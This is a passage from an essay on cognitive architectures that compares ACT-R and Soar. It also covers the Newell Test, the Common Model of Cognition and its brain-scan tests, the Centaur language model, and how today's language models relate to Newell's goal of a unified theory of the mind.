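ACT-R, the successor to John Anderson's Act*, never made the uniformity bet. It has kept facts and productions in separate memories from the start. Much of its account of human memory rests on a number called activation, which reflects how recently and how often a person has used a fact. (ACT-R's own name for a stored fact is a "chunk", which has nothing to do with Soar's chunks.) The basic formula is

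*B* = ln Σ *t*^(−*d*),

where each *t* is the number of seconds since one use of the fact, Σ adds up all the uses, and *d* sets how fast the effect of a use fades. The usual value of *d* is 0.5.

Suppose someone used a fact 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. The recent use contributes 4^(−0.5) = 0.5 and the older one 100^(−0.5) = 0.1. The sum is 0.6, so *B* = ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51. An hour later, with no further use, the two uses contribute almost equally, about 0.017 each, and *B* is about −3.4.

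ACT-R uses activation to predict how people recall facts. Leaving aside context and random noise, the time it needs to retrieve a fact is proportional to e^(−*B*), so this fact would take about 18 times as long to recall after the hour. If the fact's activation has dropped below a threshold, ACT-R cannot recall it. Context adds activation to facts connected with what the person is currently thinking about.

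The same formula produces a practice curve. If someone uses a fact at regular intervals, the sum eventually grows as the square root of the number of uses. Four times as much practice then roughly halves the retrieval time, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Newell and Rosenbloom had explained the power law by proposing that people store ever larger patterns. In ACT-R, a power law arises because a single fact becomes easier to retrieve, so researchers cannot use the shape of the curve to choose between the two explanations.

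The two architectures also select actions differently. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison, though Laird is hardly neutral, having led Soar's development since the 1990s. ACT-R fires one production at a time. When several match, it chooses mainly by utility, a number it learns from reward. Soar fires all its matching productions at once and uses the results to choose one operator. Modelers who use either architecture put the time for one such step at about 50 milliseconds.

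ACT-R has no equivalent of Soar's impasses, so a modeler who wants it to reason about its own difficulties has to write productions for that. Laird notes that researchers have done relatively little work on this kind of reasoning in ACT-R.

He sees working memory as perhaps the most fundamental difference. Soar can hold any number of items there, while ACT-R has a fixed set of buffers, each with room for one fact. When adding a long column of figures, a Soar model can keep every intermediate total in working memory. An ACT-R model may have to put a total into its memory for facts and retrieve it later, which takes time and can fail. People are slow and forgetful when they do such sums in their heads, so ACT-R's limits help it as a psychological theory, though they are a drawback in a robot.

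ACT-R's architecture is not completely fixed. Many ACT-R models add modules with their own buffers for a particular task, such as one that holds intermediate results in understanding a sentence. These additions give the modeler the kind of freedom that Newell objected to in 1973. The standard architecture has also grown. By 2021 Anderson and his colleagues had worked on modules for estimating short periods of time and for learning how to set the controls of a task.

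Both architectures turn slow reasoning into new productions. Suppose one ACT-R production retrieves the sum of 3 and 4 from memory, and the next gives it as the answer. ACT-R can combine them into a production that answers 7 without the retrieval. It gives the new production a low utility at first and raises it each time it learns the same production again, so the new production comes into use gradually. A Soar chunk can summarize much longer reasoning, and Soar uses it at the first opportunity. This is convenient in an agent but too quick for a model of human learning. When Laird and his colleagues tried to match human skill learning closely, they had to change Soar so that it learned a production several times before using it. The need for this change counts against chunking as Newell described it in 1990.

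### Different aims

These differences follow from what each group wanted. Laird writes that modeling human behavior shaped ACT-R, while building general AI agents shaped Soar, although each group has also done some of both. This is a considerable change for Soar, which Newell had presented to psychologists as an example of a theory of the human mind. There were early signs of it. By 1987, the year of the Harvard lectures, Stanford's psychology department had lost interest in keeping Rosenbloom, who thinks this may have been because his work had too little to do with human data. After Newell died, the Carnegie Mellon group lasted only a few years, and the military project took Soar further toward engineering.

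People still use Soar for detailed models of human behavior, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* cites examples from 2021 and 2022, but the paper describes AI agents as Soar's main focus. ACT-R's modelers have compared their programs' behavior with people's response times, errors and learning in a wide range of experiments.

Anderson and his colleagues have also used brain scans to test ACT-R. They linked its modules to regions of the brain, including one module for retrieving facts and another for selecting productions. The times at which a model uses each module predict when activity in the matching region should rise and fall. Soar's developers hold that the important regularities of the mind lie above the level of neurons, and they make no claim about how the brain carries them out, so brain scans can't test a Soar model in this way.

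Soar and ACT-R differ less in how widely they are used. Laird calls them the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Newell wanted communities to form around unified theories, and one did form around Soar. It had grown to more than a hundred researchers by the early 1990s, and Soar's developers held their 44th workshop in 2024. The 1987 Soar paper has more than 4,000 citations.

### Soar and language models

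Much of the newest work on Soar is engineering. The project's list of publications for 2025 includes papers on a system that helps teams of drones interpret their missions, a manufacturing assistant, and a lane-changing method for self-driving cars that combines Soar with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

The list also includes work by Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird on large language models. In their *Eliciting problem specifications for LLM-Modulo cognitive systems*, a language model uses its broad knowledge of the world to draft a problem space from an English description of a task. Soar's users had usually done this by hand, turning the description into states and operators themselves. A conventional problem solver then searches the space for a solution, in steps that a person can inspect. Another of their papers, *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM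 Agents*, looks in agents built around language models for designs familiar from older architectures.

Since at least 1973, Newell had wanted a program that could take instructions. In the late 1970s he led a project to build a production system that would learn job-shop scheduling from instructions in English. It failed, and Rosenbloom, who worked on it as a student, regards large language models as partly a revival of the idea. These models make Soar far easier to instruct, but they add little to it as a theory of the mind, because the understanding happens in a neural network outside the architecture. Newell wanted a unified theory to explain, among other things, how people understand instructions.

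## Whether the study of the mind became unified

Newell wanted unified theories to compete to explain the same things. In 2003, the year his thirty-year forecast came due, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a proposal for judging them, *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (Anderson and Lebiere, 2004). Its twelve criteria come from two lists that Newell published in 1980 and 1990. Nine are things a human mind has to do, and the other three require that it could develop in a child, evolve, and run on a brain.

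Newell thought psychologists neglected such questions. He complained that theorists of short-term memory never showed that a person with the memory they described could function intelligently. Anderson and Lebiere added that a theory that predicts exactly how people recall a list is still wrong if it implies that nobody could follow a story.

John Anderson and Christian Lebiere graded both their own theory, ACT-R, and classical connectionism. Classical connectionism is a family of neural networks that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units and have no built-in symbols or rules.

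| Criterion | Question for the theory | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behavior | Can it compute anything computable, with humanlike lapses? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Is it as fast as people, on its own timing assumptions? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behavior | Does its behavior serve real needs? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | What happens as its store of knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
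| Dynamic behavior | Can it cope in a world that changes unexpectedly? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Could it take a test of reading comprehension? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what phenomena such as implicit learning are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it cover the main kinds of human learning? | Better | Better |
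| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities change? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it bear on how the mind evolved, or on other animals? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts map onto the brain? | Best | Worse |

The grades rank each theory's results only against its own other results. Every theory gets one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so the table cannot show which theory is ahead. Anderson and Lebiere had first given letter grades to ACT-R alone. When reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory, they did not think they should grade a competitor against their own. Because the spread is fixed, even a much improved ACT-R would get the same set of grades. A theory's builders can use the test to see where to work next, but not to measure whether the field is advancing.

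ACT-R's best grade was for speed, because every step in an ACT-R model takes a stated time. Undergraduates in Anderson and Lebiere's classes were building models that predicted people's response times without adjusting any parameters. The same time limits made language difficult to model, and it remained uncertain whether ACT-R could process text as fast as a human reader.

Connectionists and ACT-R researchers both modeled how children learn the English past tense. Children often go through a stage of adding "-ed" to irregular verbs, and connectionists had shown that a network could make such errors with no rule built into it. Niels Taatgen and Anderson then built an ACT-R model that starts by recalling past tenses it has encountered or copying the pattern of a similar verb. It gradually turns the copying into a general rule, overuses the rule, and recovers as its memories of common irregular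 verbs grow stronger. The model learns this without being corrected. It also explains why irregular verbs tend to be common, since a rare exception would be too hard to recall. Critics pointed out that its treatment of sound was limited, and Anderson and Lebiere accepted this.

### Objections to the test

Some commentators objected to the choice of theories. Francisco Calvo Garzón called classical connectionism a straw man, because newer networks with two-way connections and other learning rules would have done better. Joseph Agassi objected to the criteria, arguing that nobody understood language or learning well enough to say whether a theory had captured them.

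Richard Young thought computational universality, the ability to compute anything computable, was the wrong test of flexibility, because a programmer can force a universal architecture to do any task, however unnatural. He proposed asking how much forcing a task takes. The architecture deserves the credit if a model succeeds with a few additions that let the architecture work as it normally would, but the credit belongs to the modeler if the architecture has to be overridden. Tasks that are easy for people should also be easy for the architecture. Anderson and Lebiere said this test was better than their own version, though Young had not yet defined how to measure it. It also offers a way to approach the problem Cooper and Shallice had raised with Soar, of distinguishing the theory from the programming.

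Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord went furthest and declared the whole computational approach dead. They argued that ACT-R could not represent nested beliefs, such as a mystery reader's belief that the villain believes that the detective believes something. Its developers could attach a separate reasoning system, but then it was unclear in what sense the result was still ACT-R. Anderson and Lebiere replied that such a sweeping claim needed a proof. They also recalled that Herbert Simon used to say he already knew a theory was wrong and wanted to find out how to improve it. That is a sensible way to run a research program, but it provides no criterion for abandoning one.

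The most useful part of their reply separates two meanings of "unified". A theory can explain everything from the same few principles, or it can explain how different abilities work together in one brain. They thought Soar was meant to do both. The connectionists they were answering wanted common principles but modeled tasks separately, while work on ACT-R had given up on common principles to concentrate on integration. They remarked that nobody would try to explain breathing and digestion with one set of principles. Soar's developers also moved away from common principles when they added separate memories, so by 2008 the two main architectures were unified mostly in the second sense.

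### What the builders agree on

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom set out what they thought Soar, ACT-R and Sigma had in common. They called it the Standard Model of the Mind, after the standard model in physics, and it later became the Common Model of Cognition. Rosenbloom describes it as a more abstract architecture meant to capture a consensus about humanlike minds.

The model has five parts: perception, action, working memory, a long-term memory for facts, and a long-term memory for skills. The parts work in parallel, but the skill memory selects only one deliberate act at a time, in a cycle of about 50 milliseconds. Planning and reasoning come from long sequences of these cycles and have no modules of their own. Both long-term memories learn continually as the system acts. The 2017 outline left open how emotion, mental imagery and thinking about one's own thinking fit in. It also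 left open whether memory for events is separate from memory for facts.

One response, *Anatomy of a Task*, found the prospect of agreement far more surprising than the idea of a unified theory, which went back at least to Newell. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord questioned the standard of evidence for saying that the architectures had converged. Their doubt has some force, because Rosenbloom helped build both Soar and Sigma. Of the three architectures, only ACT-R has a separate origin, and its developers knew Newell's work well.

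*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) argues that the comparison with physics fails. Researchers who study the mind have no equivalent of the symmetry laws that make the physicists' model predictive, and they haven't agreed on the level of detail at which to list the mind's parts. Fixing an outline too early could push promising alternatives aside.

Researchers who agree on the parts of an architecture can also overlook disagreements about what is in them. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, looked at how the architectures store concepts. People may recognize a dog because it resembles a typical dog or a particular dog they remember, and when both are possible they tend to use the remembered dog. Soar had no account of how the two methods work together. ACT-R could use either, but the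 modeler had to choose which. Newell had objected to this kind of freedom in 1973. Chella and colleagues also noted that architectures usually run on small, purpose-built stores of knowledge, so their builders have seldom tested them with anything like the amount a person knows.

### Testing the Common Model on brain scans

Andrea Stocco and colleagues matched each of the Common Model's five parts to a brain region, such as the prefrontal cortex for working memory, and tested whether activity spreads between the regions as the model implies. On brain scans of people doing tasks from mathematics to recognizing emotions, the Common Model fitted better than several alternatives.

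Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, repeated the test on 168 people who were lying in a scanner with nothing to do. Their method describes changes in brain activity with the equation

d*y*/d*t* = *Ay* + *Cx*,

where *y* is the activity in the five regions, *A* holds the strengths of the connections between them, *x* stands for outside influences and *C* for the effects of those influences. Each candidate architecture allows some connections in *A* and rules out others. Since resting people have no task to drive their brains, Sibert and colleagues used slow waves of four frequencies as *x* and let every wave affect every region. This made the test harder for the Common Model, because the waves could have explained the activity without any help from the connections.

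They compared the Common Model with six rivals. Three sent all signals through one hub, and three passed them up a chain from perception to action. The odds favored the Common Model over each rival by more than 10^250 to 1. That figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the method multiplies the odds from each person, and an average of about 31 to 1 across 168 people is enough to produce it. A second analysis, which allowed different people to have different architectures, gave the Common Model a 96.4 percent probability of being the most common. Connection strengths at rest also correlated strongly with those during tasks, at 0.83 on average.

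This is good evidence that the brain uses the same broad wiring in both states, but it supports much less of the Common Model than one might infer from the odds. The method can only compare architectures that somebody has thought of, and all seven used the same five regions. One rival, with working memory as the hub, differs from the Common Model mainly in lacking a direct link between perception and action. The scanner took an image every 720 milliseconds, long enough for about 14 of the model's cycles, so the test cannot show whether the mind selects one act every 50 milliseconds.

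### Three hundred architectures

Newell asked for many unified theories, and many were developed. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around 300 cognitive architectures, at least a third of them still active. They found 195 named in surveys, online catalogs and searches, and reviewed 84 that had a working program, several published papers and at least one practical use. Forty-nine of these were active, and together the 84 had produced more than 900 practical projects.

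Few of these architectures are what Newell had in mind. Only a small number, including Soar and ACT-R, explicitly aim at general intelligence. Others deal with one ability, such as attention, or one job, such as inspecting surfaces for defects (ARDIS) or composing music (MusiCog). Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that researchers still disagree about the goals of the research and how an architecture should be built. Most surveys include the same half-dozen architectures, and most of the others get a brief mention in a catalog.

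A program for inspecting surfaces is not a rival to a model of memory, so most of the 300 are better described as separate projects than as candidates for a unified theory. Still, the work has been somewhat cumulative. Symbolic architectures were popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, but most new architectures since 2000 have been hybrids that combine symbols with numerical or neural-network methods. ACT-R and Soar also moved toward hybrid designs, and researchers who began on opposite sides now use more of the same mechanisms than they did in 1990.

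### Experimental psychology after 1973

Outside architecture research, the old habits were still easy to find in 2003. Erik Altmann gave an example from research on task switching in his commentary on Anderson and Lebiere. People are slower on the first trial after a switch, even when they have had time to prepare. The leading explanation was that part of the preparation has to wait until the next stimulus appears. Altmann objected that this only renames the finding, because it leaves the purpose of the waiting unexplained.

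Researchers had used ACT-R to develop two better explanations. In one, random noise sometimes delays the step that switches tasks. In the other, which Altmann helped develop, people encode the new task a second time, and simulations showed that this reduces errors. The shared architecture had made both accounts more precise, but Altmann knew of no behavioral experiment that could decide between them.

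Anderson and Lebiere did not think psychology had matured either. They ended by quoting Newell's 1973 description of a mature science and saying that psychologists would finally achieve it if they worked with a broad set of criteria.

Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who had worked with Simon on chess, checked again in 2017 by comparing the papers in a journal issue on video games with Newell's 1973 advice. Video games are a natural modern choice for Newell's single complex task. About half the papers paid close attention to players' strategies, but several still averaged over them. Only two used computational models, and neither model could both play its game and match human data. No paper analyzed one game systematically. The sample is small but informative, because Newell's advice should have been easiest to follow in research on complex games.

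The best-known recent revival of the complaint is "Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature", by Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries in 2024. They argue that experiments fail to add up because each differs from the others in ways nobody records. Studies of whether groups outperform individuals, for example, vary in the task, group size and much else, so results that seem to conflict may not. Almaatouq and his colleagues want researchers to list these dimensions first, treat every possible experiment as a point in the resulting space, and run a large sample of them. Sampling is unavoidable because ten dimensions with three settings each already allow 59,049 experiments. A theory then has to predict the results of experiments that were not used to develop it.

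One group of critics included Richard Shiffrin, whose 1968 memory model Newell had both admired and criticized. They defended testing ideas piecemeal and saw the proposal as another attempt to automate scientific thinking. The proposal addresses Newell's complaint that results cannot be combined. It does less to address his deeper complaint, because two people in the same experiment can still use different methods, and a map of experiments will not show which method each person used.

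### Centaur

In July 2025 *Nature* published Centaur, a model that covers more experiments than any architecture has. Marcel Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each session in plain English. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. They presented Centaur as a first step toward a unified theory of cognition.

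To test Centaur, the researchers left a tenth of the participants out of the training data. In all but one case, it predicted these people's choices better than the specialized models psychologists had built for the individual experiments. On average it gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialized models and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means calculated from the published scores.) Centaur also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, or gave it a kind of reasoning problem that was missing from its training.

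Centaur reads its instructions, as Newell's all-purpose program of 1973 was meant to. But Newell wanted that program to help find the mind's control structure, and Centaur has the control structure of a language model. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues called it a model without a theory. They found that it could recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. A system without human limits can still predict human choices on tasks where those limits don't affect performance.

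Binz and colleagues answer that good predictions can help people find explanations. In one experiment, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple model of decision-making missed. They used those choices to improve the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur, while remaining easy to understand. Centaur was useful here, but the explanation lies in the simple model, which covers one task.

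A later test by Wei Liu and Nai Ding also casts doubt on the predictions. They replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give a particular answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the data that do not depend on understanding the task, which weakens the comparison with Newell's instructable program.

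### Today's AI systems

Language models have made some of the grades from 2003 out of date. Anderson and Lebiere wrote that connectionist models were hardly ready to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on its reading and writing section. Anderson and Lebiere also marked connectionism "worse" on vast knowledge, which is now one of the clearest strengths of neural networks. In 2016 Kotseruba and Tsotsos had left deep learning out of their survey because it was mainly solving practical problems and offered no unified framework.

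The systems that achieved this look only partly like what Newell expected. A language model uses one general mechanism for a very wide range of tasks, which is close to the uniformity he wanted in Soar. The text it is processing serves as a kind of working memory, and agents built on such models pursue goals, use tools and keep notes. But the model's long-term knowledge is spread across billions of numerical weights, not stored in separate productions that a researcher could read. Those weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, whereas Soar was meant to learn as it worked. As Anderson and Lebiere warned, a system could meet all of Newell's criteria without working the way a human mind does.
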